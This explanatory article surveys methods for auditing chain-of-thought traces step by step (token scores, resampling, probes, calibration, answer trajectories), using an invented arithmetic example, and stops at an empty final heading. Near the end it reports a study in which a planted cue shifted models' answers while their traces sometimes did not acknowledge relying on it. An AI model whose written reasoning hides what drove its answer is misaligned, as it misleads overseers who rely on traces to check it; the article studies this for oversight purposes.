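# Auditing chain-of-thought reasoning step by step: confidence measures, controlled edits and the causes of errors

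## What is being audited, and against what?

A chain of thought, or trace, is the intermediate text that a language model writes between reading a question and giving its answer. A step-by-step audit tries to find which step went wrong and caused a wrong answer. It scores the model's confidence at each step, changes or re-runs steps to see how this affects the answer, or examines the numbers inside the model as it writes.

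A small problem shows what there is to measure. Ana has £20, buys 4 pencils at £3 each and spends half her change on a notebook. How much is left? The change is £8, so the right answer is £4. Suppose a model writes this instead:

- S1: 4 × 3 = 12
- S2: 20 − 12 = 9
- S3: half of 9 is 4.50
- S4: answer 4.50

The trace is an invention, and so are all the probabilities given for it below.

### How a model writes a trace

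A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It reads the whole text so far and gives every possible next token a probability. The software picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, and adds it to the end. The model then reads the longer text again from the top. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds solving a problem on a whiteboard. The person can add only one word before each reset, and afterward has only what is on the board. The model also computes many internal numbers on each pass, but it would compute the same ones again from the same text, so only the text carries work forward.

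Writing things down also helps because one pass runs through a fixed number of layers, the successive stages of computation, and can only do so much. Writing T tokens gives the model T passes in a row instead of one (*Ceiling of a Task*, 2026). *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) adds that a result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only through a written token, so any long enough run of serial reasoning has to pass through the trace somewhere. The trace still may not contain all of the reasoning, just as a person at a whiteboard may do three sums in their head and write up only the last.

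An error spreads the same way. Once S2 is written, S3 uses its 9. But the 20 and the 12 are still in the trace too, so a later pass could redo the subtraction. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how strongly models follow their own mistakes by having them keep a running sum over many turns of a conversation and planting errors in the record of earlier turns. More planted errors made the models less accurate at turn 100, and larger models were no more resistant. Models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected. Because the planted errors were in earlier turns rather than inside a single trace, the result applies to traces only by analogy.

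### Where one step ends

A trace doesn't come divided into steps, so the auditor has to choose a rule for dividing it. *TRACES* (2026) lists four in use: splitting at each token or sentence, splitting at each paragraph, prompting the model to write special markers between its thoughts, and having a model divide the finished text. The paragraph rule, which splits at every blank line, seems to be the most common.

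Splitting a trace into steps at blank lines is a rough rule. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) tested 200 blank lines from each of two collections of traces by having three language models vote on whether the meaning shifted there. It shifted at 33.5% of the blank lines in one collection and 28.0% in the other, compared with 2.5% and 1.0% of the comparison points inside a step. So a step cut this way seldom contains two thoughts, but one thought often spans several steps. Other models divide their writing differently. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that some solutions broke into many logically incomplete fragments while others put several steps of reasoning into one long paragraph, and it used a language model to re-divide all of them before human experts saw them.

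Dividing a trace into sentences creates a different problem, because many sentences make no claim. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) divided 13 traces into 2,030 sentences and found a checkable claim in only 1,171. The rest were sentences like "let us consider this approach". *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) used much larger steps, merging neighbouring paragraphs until each step had at least 400 tokens. That rule would turn Ana's whole trace into one step. Readers therefore need to know how a trace was divided to interpret a finding such as "one step in fifty mattered".

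### True, sure, or decisive

Audits often conflate whether a step is true, whether the model was sure of it, and whether it changed the answer. In the pencil trace, the answers to these three questions don't always match. Suppose the probability that the model will end up answering 4.50 is 0.05 at the start and after S1, 0.90 after S2, 0.97 after S3 and 0.99 after S4. The probability of the correct answer, 4, falls from 0.92 before S2 to 0.06 after it. The "sure" column below gives the probability that the model assigned to each step's text.

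| Step | True? | Sure? | Chance of answering 4.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Yes | 0.95 | 0.05, unchanged |
| S2 | No | 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.90 |
| S3 | Not of Ana's money | 0.90 | 0.90 to 0.97 |
| S4 | No | 0.97 | 0.97 to 0.99 |

The low probability of S2 follows from the answer probabilities before and after it. The chance that the model answers 4.50 is one in twenty just before S2 and nine in ten after it, so the model can have given S2 a probability of at most 0.05 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.056. This slip was an unlucky draw, because a model that reliably got 20 − 12 wrong would have given S2 a high probability, and 4.50 would have been its likely answer from the start.

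The solution needs S1, but including it doesn't change the outcome, because the model would almost certainly have worked out the 12 anyway. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measure a step's importance as its advantage, which is how much including the step changes the probability of a given outcome. They accept that a logically necessary step can score zero. They also found two steps in one geometry solution that read almost alike, both suggesting that there might be a mistake. One didn't change the model's chance of reaching its final answer, while the other, which uncovered a sign error, raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

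Nor does a false step always spoil the result. Among solutions with a correct final answer, Zheng and colleagues' experts found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and in 51.8% of those to the hardest olympiad-level set. An auditor who took a right answer as proof of right steps would have been wrong about half the time on that set. (Whether a trace reflects what actually determined the answer is a further matter, called faithfulness, which experimenters usually test by editing the text.)

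### Which step is the wrong one?

S3 follows correctly from S2, since half of 9 is 4.50, but it is false as a statement of what Ana has left. Whether an audit should flag S3 depends on what "the wrong step" means, and researchers have defined this in several incompatible ways.

Zheng and colleagues ask only for the earliest error. Once a solution has computed x = 2 where it should have 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but no help in solving the problem, so judging whether it is correct becomes subjective. Under this rule, S2 is wrong and S3 gets no verdict. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) goes further and discards everything after the first incorrect step. This gives clean data, but detectors are never tested on the part of a trace where errors spread.

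*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) keeps the later steps but labels them separately. S2 is a native error because it is wrong in itself, while S3 is an accumulation error, a valid step that rests on a false premise. Under the rule in *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, a later step is incorrect if it uses an earlier error to advance the argument, but not if it only restates the position. Sinha and colleagues score each update on its own, regardless of the state before it, so they would count S3 as correct. A detector that flagged S2, S3 and S4 would therefore be right about all three under the *AudioProcessBench* rule, but S3 and S4 would be false positives under the rule Sinha and colleagues use.

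Other definitions depend on what happens after the step. In *InT* (2026), an error is critical only if the trace never corrects it. If the model had gone on to write "wait, 20 − 12 is 8", S2 would still be false but no longer critical. Subhnil and colleagues have the model continue many times from points along a failed trace, and look for the first point where the share of correct answers drops to 0.1 or below and stays there, whether or not the step itself is true. That share is 0.92 before S2 and 0.06 after it, so S2 qualifies.

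In a four-line trace with one uncorrected error, every rule for identifying a single faulty step identifies S2. In long traces in which the model revises its work, a checker of individual steps can flag a different step from the one after which the model can no longer reach the right answer. Some failed traces have no such step for any method to find. In Subhnil and colleagues' data from two small Qwen3 models on hard mathematics, the most common kind of failure was on problems that the model could hardly ever solve from the outset.

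### Measuring confidence

Step confidence is a score for how sure the model is of one step, given everything before it. In the table, S3 has a step confidence of 0.90. Answer confidence is the probability that the model gives a particular final answer if it continues from a given step. For the answer 4.50 after S2, this is also 0.90, but the match is a coincidence. The answer trajectory is the full sequence of answer confidences (0.05, 0.05, 0.90, 0.97, 0.99). Usage varies between papers, and *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) uses "step confidence" to mean the model's commitment to a final answer.

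Stated confidence is the confidence a model expresses when asked, so "I am 80% sure" counts as 0.8. It can differ from the model's underlying probabilities, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that either can be well calibrated while the other is poorly calibrated. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, estimated internal confidence in three ways and found that the estimates disagreed substantially on identical traces.

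Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. In the illustration that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) use in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 80 of 100 predictions made at 0.8 should turn out right. The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

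ECE = Σ (predictions in bin ÷ all predictions) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model makes 50 claims with 0.9 confidence, of which 40 are right, and 50 with 0.6 confidence, of which 30 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.05.

AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct predictions from incorrect ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect prediction are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher score. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for a perfect ranking. If the correct predictions score 0.9 and 0.6 and the incorrect ones 0.7 and 0.3, the bet wins in three of the four pairings, so AUROC is 0.75.

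An audit needs both ECE and AUROC. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns about a degenerate case in which a model assigns 0.7 confidence to everything and is right 70% of the time. Its ECE is zero because its confidence matches its accuracy on average, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence can't help an auditor find the bad step. Developers seldom publish either figure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports of nine recent model families and found that none included calibration results.

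Both measures also need a standard of correctness, which is often missing for individual steps. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) had no step labels and scored every step against the final answer. Its reported ECE, which rises from 0.186 at step 0 to 0.312 at step 7, therefore measures how well confidence at a given step predicts eventual success, not whether the step itself is correct. In the pencil trace, S1 would count as a failure by that measure even though its calculation, 4 × 3 = 12, is correct.

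A hidden state is the list of numbers that the model computes at one token and one layer. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but a toy example might be (2, −1). A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something from hidden states. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the total into a probability. With weights of 1 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.5, the toy state gives a total of 1 and a probability of 0.73. The labels in the training data determine what that probability refers to. Subhnil and colleagues trained one probe on whether the final answer was right. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on whether copying a state into a run without a reasoning trace would correct the answer, and neither this label nor the previous one marks a step as true or false.

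### From prompts to long traces

Korbak and colleagues trace the chain of thought to a handful of papers from 2021 and 2022, the best known by Wei and colleagues (2022). Prompting a model to write out its reasoning made it better at hard tasks and gave people a way to read that reasoning. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a large set of model-written solutions to competition mathematics in which people had judged the individual steps. The dataset led to much of the work on trained step checkers. It split solutions into steps at newlines, and *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites this precedent to defend using the same rule.

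Starting in 2024, OpenAI, followed by DeepSeek and others, trained reasoning models, which write at length before they answer. This training mainly rewards the final answer, and the trace improves only to the extent that it helps reach one. The trace also gets much longer. Du and colleagues counted dozens of steps to just over a hundred in small Qwen3 models with thinking mode off, and hundreds to more than a thousand with it on. A trace that long can contain a false start, its correction and a second mistake, and its first wrong line may have nothing to do with the wrong answer.

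## How is confidence in a single step measured?

The pencil trace included a confidence for each step. For a real trace, the auditor has to compute these confidences, and the available methods measure quite different things.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Token scores | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Carrying earlier doubt forward | A score for each step; one method also needs hidden states | Little |
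| Inferring which steps are true | Token probabilities, plus the correct answer or a fine-tuned model | Up to hundreds of scoring passes per trace |
| Resampling the step | A model that will continue a half-written trace | About ten continuations per step |
| Stated confidence | The text | One more question, or a judge model |
| Agreement with correct traces | Other traces for the same question, or a network trained on such traces | About 20 traces per question |
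| Claims against evidence | A second model that checks claims | At least two checks per step |

### Token scores

A token score reuses the probabilities that the model computed while it was writing. The simplest is the mean log-probability of a step's L tokens:

mean log-probability = (1 ÷ L) × Σ ln(probability of each token written)

Raising e to the mean log-probability gives a kind of average probability per token, between 0 and 1. Suppose S2 consists of the five tokens 20, −, 12, = and 9. The first four were almost certain. For the last, the model gave 8 a probability of 0.93, 9 a probability of 0.05 and 7 a probability of 0.02. The mean log-probability is ln(0.05) ÷ 5, or −0.60, which converts to a score of 0.55. The whole step had a probability of only 0.05, but averaging over the tokens makes the score much higher. If the same error had appeared in a 20-token sentence whose other tokens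 were almost certain, the score would have been 0.86. The lowest token probability does reveal the error, but it would also flag an unusual word in a true sentence.

Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability at each token:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p, summed over every token that could come next

Entropy is 0 bits when one token is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. At the last token of S2 it is 0.43 bits, and the average over the step is 0.09 bits. By this measure, the model wrote a false step with high confidence. Entropy depends on the probabilities of the possible tokens, not on which one the software drew, so it would have been the same if the model had written the correct 8. It therefore can't detect an error caused by an unlucky draw.

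Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, built a method called DeepConf on a similar score, which uses only the k likeliest tokens at each position:

token confidence = −(1 ÷ k) × Σ ln(probability of each of the k likeliest tokens)

Higher values mean more confidence. With k = 2, a split of 0.99 and 0.01 scores 2.31, while an even split scores 0.69. The score rises when one token has nearly all the probability because the other's log-probability is then very negative. Like entropy, the score doesn't depend on which token the model wrote. It also has no upper limit. To fit it between 0 and 1, Gani and colleagues average it over each step, divide by 8 and cap the result at 1. They chose 8 based on the range of values they had observed, so the scaled score isn't a probability.

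Fu and colleagues use the score to choose between traces, not to find a bad step. They average it over sliding windows of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, many times the length of Ana's whole trace, because an average over a whole trace can hide a short stretch of low confidence. They then rate each trace by its lowest-scoring windows or its last 2,048 tokens, and take a vote among the answers from the best-rated traces. With the model GPT-OSS-120B on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, keeping the top tenth of 512 traces by their final 2,048 tokens gave 99.9% accuracy, against 97.0% for an ordinary majority vote. On the 2025 HMMT competition, the same filter lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9%. The score may partly reflect the length of the trace.

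Token scores have performed poorly in tests on single steps. In *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran three open models on grade-school mathematics, competition mathematics and questions that combine facts from several passages. GPT-4o labelled each step right or wrong. Across the nine combinations of model and dataset, mean log-probability had an AUROC between 0.25 and 0.51, and entropy between 0.41 and 0.61. At 0.25, the score mostly ranks steps in the wrong order. Reversing it would give 0.75, but an auditor would need labelled steps to know to reverse it.

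*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* reports that token-based confidence stayed above 0.8 whether or not the final answer was right. Confidence based on how often sampled answers agreed ranged more widely, from 0.14 to 0.75.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Aware Alignment Makes Reasoning LLMs More Reliable*, argue that wrong steps can score well because token probabilities follow fluency and familiar patterns, so a stock phrase containing a logical error gets a higher probability than a sound but unfamiliar derivation. They keep the confidence score, which is the negative of average entropy, and retrain the model. (Their formula as printed gives positive entropy, so a higher number would mean more doubt.) An outside model judges whether each step is correct, and training then favors correct steps the model was unsure about and correct alternatives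 to wrong ones. This raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five mathematics benchmarks from 44.4% to 50.6%, but that accuracy is for final answers, so the gain doesn't by itself show that low confidence now identifies the faulty step.

### Carrying earlier doubt forward

S3's high token score doesn't reflect any doubt about S2. One fix is to multiply the step confidences together. Chen and colleagues do this to score a partial trace, and they drop the trace if the product is too low. Five steps at 0.95 each give 0.95⁵, or about 0.77.

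Multiplying the confidences of five steps would give the chance that all five are right if errors at different steps were independent. They aren't, because later steps reuse earlier results. If each step is right 95% of the time, the chance that all five are right could be anywhere from 0.75, if no two errors occur in the same trace, to 0.95, if they always occur together. When an error at one step causes errors at later steps, the chance moves closer to 0.95.

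Multiplication would also be valid without independence if each 0.95 were the probability that a step is right given that every earlier step is right. But the model computes its probabilities from the preceding text, including any mistakes in it. The 0.90 for S3 is the probability of that line after "20 − 12 = 9", so it can't be used to judge whether Ana has £4.50 left. The product also shrinks as traces get longer, so a hundred steps at 0.95 multiply to 0.006 even if every step is correct.

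Mao and Venkat (2026), in *Recurrent Confidence Chain*, blend each step's score with the history instead. Their method first computes a local score, q. It compares the hidden states of the step's tokens with those of the previous step, keeps the links above a threshold, and averages the token probabilities that pass through those links. A running score, p, then mixes this with what came before:

p₁ = q₁, and after that pᵢ = δ × qᵢ + (1 − δ) × pᵢ₋₁

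Gani and colleagues set δ to 0.4 when they reimplemented it. If we use the "sure" column of the pencil table (0.95, 0.05, 0.90, 0.97) as the local scores, the running scores are 0.95, 0.59, 0.71 and 0.82. S3 falls from 0.90 to 0.71, as intended. But S2 rises from 0.05 to 0.59 because its running score includes S1's high score, which makes the error harder to locate. The effect of S2's low score also fades too fast. Five steps later, that score would have a weight of only 3% in the running score, while the false 9 would still be affecting the result.

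*Probabilistic Chain-of-Thought*, by Saravanakumar, Wesenie and colleagues, uses a hidden Markov model. Such a model describes a sequence of states that can't be observed directly. Each state depends only on the one before and produces a visible signal. Here the hidden state is whether a step is correct, and the signal is the step's confidence score.

For illustration, suppose a step is right 95% of the time after a right step but only 10% of the time after a wrong one, and that right steps get a high score 90% of the time and wrong steps 60% of the time. If S2 has a 0.05 chance of being right, then before S3's own score is considered, S3's chance of being right is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 0.14. A high score for S3 raises this only to 0.20. The full calculation, called the forward-backward algorithm, also works back from the last step, so low scores later in the trace reduce the estimated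 chance that earlier steps are right.

On two mathematics benchmarks, this method cut expected calibration error by 76% compared with the best simple rule. Using the results to decide when the model should reconsider raised accuracy by 14.7 percentage points but used twice as many tokens. Saravanakumar and colleagues report that the method worked with three different confidence scores, but the score must carry some information about whether a step is right. If right and wrong steps scored high equally often, S3 would stay at 0.14 whatever its score, and the output would reflect only the assumptions about how errors spread. The method also assumes that each step depends only on the one just before it, but a real step may use a number from ten lines earlier.

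### Working back from the answer

Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, also treat the correctness of each step as hidden, but they infer it from the correct answer. Their method, Veracity Search, looks for the string of true/false labels, v, with the highest value of

R(v) = P(labels v, followed by the correct answer | question and trace)

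For the pencil trace, the labels "true, false, false, false" should make the model more likely to continue with the answer 4 than four "trues" would. Four steps allow 16 strings of labels and 13 steps allow 8,192, so the search doesn't try them all. It builds a first guess one label at a time, then repeatedly flips a random label. It always keeps a flip that raises R and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, which helps the search move on from a poor guess.

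With 200 of these flips, the search correctly labelled 91% to 96% of steps in logic puzzles about invented creatures, depending on the model. No method that only prompted the same models for labels got above 69%. On grade-school mathematics, the search reached only 61% to 75%, which was 5 to 9 percentage points better than the best prompting method for each model. Kim and colleagues point out that flagging a false statement in a logic puzzle also corrects it, since its opposite must be true. After flagging "20 − 12 = 9", a model still has to calculate the correct answer.

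An auditor often doesn't have the correct answer, so Kim and colleagues fine-tuned models to label new traces without it, using labels that the search had produced for 5,000 puzzles. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B was right about 96% of the time on puzzles both shorter and longer than those it was trained on. But most of the errors in these experiments were artificial. In the tests on longer puzzles, the researchers flipped half of all the statements, which is very different from one natural slip in an otherwise sound trace. Their smaller tests on natural errors were encouraging, but they say broader follow-up is needed.

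### Resampling the step

Another way to measure confidence in a step is to have the model write it again. Gani and colleagues give the model the question and all the steps before the one being scored. They draw ten continuations of up to 200 tokens and count how many are consistent with the original step. If seven are, the step's confidence is 0.7.

Resampling catches the slip in S2. The model has a 0.05 chance of writing 9, so it would usually repeat the slip in at most one of ten attempts, giving S2 a score of 0 or 0.1. But resampling would miss a habitual slip if all ten continuations repeated it. A sound step can also score badly if there are several good ways to proceed and the continuations take different ones.

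Ten samples give only a rough estimate. If the true rate of agreement is 0.5, the standard error is about 0.16, so scores of 0.4 and 0.6 are hard to tell apart. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, since a 200-step trace would need 2,000 continuations. Gani and colleagues score at most 20 steps per trace, always including the first and last. Scoring up to 100 steps hardly changed their averages over a dataset. Twenty steps are therefore enough for comparing models, but an auditor looking for one bad step in a 200-step trace would leave 90% of the steps unscored.

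### What the model says about its own confidence

A simpler method is to ask the model whether a step is correct. Liu and colleagues did this with each model and used the probability it gave to "true" as the score. The AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.53, roughly what guessing would achieve.

Traces also express confidence without anyone asking, through words like "clearly" and "maybe". Gani and colleagues' main question in their 2026 study was whether this wording matches the model's internal confidence. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1. In the examples they gave it, "The answer is 100" counts as 1.0 and a sentence with "probably" as about 0.7. They then scored each step by

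faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|

S2's faithfulness score depends heavily on which measure of internal confidence is used. S2 is stated without hedging, so its decisiveness is about 1. Its faithfulness is 0.55 if internal confidence is the mean log-probability score of 0.55, but only 0.05 if it is the expected resampling score of 0.05.

The choice of confidence measure also affected their results. Across steps, the rank correlation between decisiveness and internal confidence was 0.45 for the DeepConf score, 0.21 for Recurrent Confidence Chain and 0.16 for resampling, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relationship. DeepConf may match best because it is calculated from the same token probabilities that produce the wording. If so, the match is less trustworthy, since both could reflect surface fluency.

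On hard questions, accuracy fell much further than any of the confidence measures. The reasoning model QwQ-32B answered 87% of the AIME problems correctly but only 11% of those in HLE, a set of expert-level questions from many fields.

| QwQ-32B | AIME | HLE |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| Decisiveness of wording | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Recurrent Confidence Chain | 0.89 | 0.82 |
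| DeepConf score | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Resampling | 0.79 | 0.70 |

A trace can contain many correct steps and still end in a wrong answer, so the step scores did not have to fall by 76 points. Still, an auditor who saw an average of 0.82 would probably not guess that almost nine in ten answers were wrong.

Hedging isn't a reliable sign of internal doubt. Gani and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a version fine-tuned on long reasoning traces. On graduate-level questions, decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while the Recurrent Confidence Chain score rose from 0.91 to 0.93. The fine-tuned model wrote more hesitantly but was no less confident by that measure. Prompts that asked models to express their uncertainty faithfully left the average match between expressed and internal confidence roughly unchanged.

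### Agreement with correct traces

Liu and colleagues' method, Stepwise Confidence Attribution, works for closed models because it needs only text. For each question, they sample 20 traces and keep those that reach the right answer. A step scores high if it resembles steps in those correct traces. The score measures agreement with traces known to be correct, not the model's certainty, and Liu and colleagues explicitly use "confidence" to mean the reliability of a step.

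The simpler version, NIBS, requires no training:

step confidence = average, over the correct traces, of the step's similarity to that trace's steps

Similarity to a trace can mean similarity to its closest step or the average over all its steps. Liu and colleagues tried measuring it by comparing numerical representations of the sentences and, separately, by using a model that judges whether one sentence implies another. With closest-step matching, the first method mostly had an AUROC below 0.5, probably because contradictory steps such as "20 − 12 = 9" and "20 − 12 = 8" look almost identical. With the same matching, the implication model did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

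GIBS, the second version, also takes account of how steps connect. It turns each trace into a graph in which the nodes are intermediate results and the edges are the operations that produce them. It then finds the largest part that the graph shares with the graph of each correct trace. If a step falls in the shared part for eight of ten correct traces, its target score, m, is 0.8. A small neural network learns to predict these targets by minimizing

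loss = entropy of its scores + λ × cross-entropy between its scores and m

The first term pushes the scores toward 0 or 1, and the second penalizes scores that disagree with the targets. Once trained, the network can score a new trace without any correct traces for the question it answers.

GIBS had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.81 and beat the other methods in seven of the nine combinations. People also checked 50 failed traces from each of two models, and the step with the lowest score was the one they had identified as wrong in 60% of traces for one model and 80% for the other. GIBS did worse on ordinary prose. On PRM800K, where people labelled the steps, its AUROC was 0.66, while the best version of NIBS reached 0.82.

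The scores work better for ranking steps than as probabilities. The expected calibration error of GIBS was between 0.18 and 0.41, although Liu and colleagues call the scores well calibrated. Training GIBS pushes its scores toward 0 or 1, which may partly explain the error.

They also tested whether the scores help models fix their mistakes. Each model got one more try at questions it had answered wrongly. Telling it which steps had low confidence raised the success rate by up to 13.5% compared with telling it only that the answer was wrong. However, only the prompt that listed the low-confidence steps included the whole earlier trace, so some of the gain could come from seeing the trace again. Flagging random steps would have been a useful control.

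The method depends on the quality of the traces it treats as correct. When Liu and colleagues replaced the known answers with a majority vote, the AUROC on the multi-passage questions barely changed for Phi-4-Reasoning but fell from 0.65 to 0.57 for Llama 3.1 8B, whose majority answer was often wrong. Zheng and colleagues found that some traces with a right answer contain wrong steps, and comparing another trace with these could raise its score for repeating the same mistake.

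### Claims against evidence

The last method checks whether the evidence cited in a step justifies the confidence stated for it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) have a model write a trace in which each step makes one claim, cites passages as support and optionally states a confidence. A second model, the verifier, estimates the probability that the passages support the claim, once with the full text and once with the cited passages replaced by a placeholder.

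The test measures the distance between two probabilities, a and b, in bits:

D(a, b) = a × log₂(a ÷ b) + (1 − a) × log₂((1 − a) ÷ (1 − b))

ReqBits is the distance between the verifier's estimate without the evidence and the claimed confidence. ObsBits is how far that estimate moves when the verifier is given the evidence. If ObsBits is smaller than ReqBits, the confidence claimed for the step is higher than the evidence supports.

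Suppose a step claims 0.95, and the verifier gives it 0.5 without the cited evidence and 0.7 with it:

- ReqBits = 0.95 × log₂(0.95 ÷ 0.5) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05 ÷ 0.5) = 0.71
- ObsBits = 0.7 × log₂(0.7 ÷ 0.5) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3 ÷ 0.5) = 0.12

The evidence supplies 0.12 of the 0.71 bits required, so the step is overclaimed. The verdict doesn't require logarithms when the claimed confidence and the support with evidence are both above the support without it. In such cases, the step fails exactly when the claimed confidence is higher than the support with evidence, as it is here (0.95 against 0.7). Karim and colleagues suggest that a lower starting point, meaning lower support without the evidence, makes the test stricter because it raises ReqBits. But in these cases it also raises ObsBits and leaves the verdict unchanged. The starting point does help measure how much the citation contributed.

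The formula also doesn't distinguish evidence that raises the verifier's estimate from evidence that lowers it. If the evidence lowered the estimate from 0.5 to 0.04, ObsBits would be 0.76 and the step would pass, even though the evidence counts against it. An auditor should therefore also check that the estimate rose. The verifier in Karim and colleagues' system does label contradicted claims separately.

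In tests of the method, the required confidence was set at 0.75. In an artificial task where Mistral-7B had to recall a value across 2,048 tokens of filler, 99.5% of answers were right when the trace passed and 63.7% when it didn't. On a reading comprehension benchmark with Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 83.3% and 61.5%. Only 21% of those traces passed, so the test flagged many that had led to correct answers. Even with the full text, the verifier's average estimate was only 0.40. The test may therefore have flagged many traces because the verifier struggled to follow inferences from the text, not because their steps claimed too much.

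## How does confidence in the final answer change step by step?

To find out whether a step changed the answer, which step confidence doesn't show, an auditor cuts the trace before the first step and after each step, and has the model answer at every cut. The auditor records how likely each possible answer is at each cut, and plots these probabilities as a curve called the answer trajectory.

The table below gives the full set of invented figures for the pencil trace. The last column is the entropy of the answers in bits, counting all other answers as a single answer.

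| Cut after | 4.50 | 4 | Other | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| S1 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| S2 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| S3 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| S4 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

The curve for 4.50 jumps at S2 and barely moves afterward, so the auditor can use it to find the false subtraction. But the curve for a correct trace can jump in the same way when the model works out the result that determines the answer.

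### Getting an answer at each cut

The figures in the table assume that the model continues reasoning from each cut before it answers. Making the model answer immediately takes less computation. *Chain-of-Probe* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds the words "So, the answer is (" after each sentence of a trace and reads the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. The software reuses its stored computations for the trace so far, so each reading requires processing only the few added tokens. For questions without options, *OS-Pruner* (2026) describes a similar method, in which the prompt tells the model to put its final answer in a box and the software writes the opening of the box. With earlier methods, models kept reasoning in the answer section.

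The two procedures can give different curves for the same trace. A model that continues from S1 will probably reach 4, because it can write out the subtraction and the halving. A model that has to answer immediately must do both calculations without writing anything down, and it may fail. In a correct trace, the forced curve might therefore climb at every step while the other curve stays near 0.92. The forced curve measures whether the model can already answer, so it can rise even when the answer the model would probably reach by continuing hasn't changed.

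Auditors also differ in how they measure confidence in the answer. The simplest measure is the probability of the answer's first token. It takes only one forward pass for each point where the reasoning is cut off, but it fails when two answers start with the same token, as 4 and 4.50 do. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* discards traces with this problem. Sampling several answers and counting how often each appears avoids it and doesn't require token probabilities, but this takes more compute, and a few samples give only a rough estimate.

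A probe or the logit lens can also decode an answer from the model's inner layers while the answer is still forming. The logit lens takes the model's last stage, which turns a hidden state into token probabilities, and applies it to an earlier layer.

### Traces that move the answer and traces that follow it

Confidence in the final answer often hardly changes from step to step. Wang and colleagues use the term "early answering" for cases where the same option leads wherever the reasoning is cut off, including before the first step. In four older open models, this happened on 43% to 52% of questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and on 12% to 26% of those in BBH, a set of harder reasoning tasks. These answers were also more accurate, probably because models answer easy questions early. On MMLU, Llama 2 70B got 86% of them right, compared with 39% when its choice changed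 along the way. When the reasoning did change the answer, the change was generally from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong.

How much the trace changes the answer also depends on the model's training. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of model on multiple-choice questions that tested common sense, analytical reasoning and science. Distilled models, which learn from traces written by a stronger reasoning model, changed their initial answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24% for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. The reasoning-trained models corrected their initial answers more often than the instruction-tuned ones.

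The instruction-tuned models mostly had flat curves, except on the hardest science questions. The distilled models' curves rose, often sharply at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this late rise as a sign that the models needed the whole trace, but the last step may just state the answer, which the model then copies. The distilled models also started much less certain, so part of their 65% may reflect poor first guesses rather than better use of the trace.

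A trace can also shift the model's answer without explaining it. In a second experiment, the researchers added a cue to the prompt, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favored a randomly chosen option, and examined cases where the model switched to that option. In the distilled models, confidence in the suggested answer often rose from step to step, whether or not the trace acknowledged relying on the cue. The reasoning-trained models were confident in the suggested answer from the start, even when their traces acknowledged relying on the cue. Whether confidence rises or stays flat therefore doesn't establish whether a trace is faithful.

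### Turning the curve into a score

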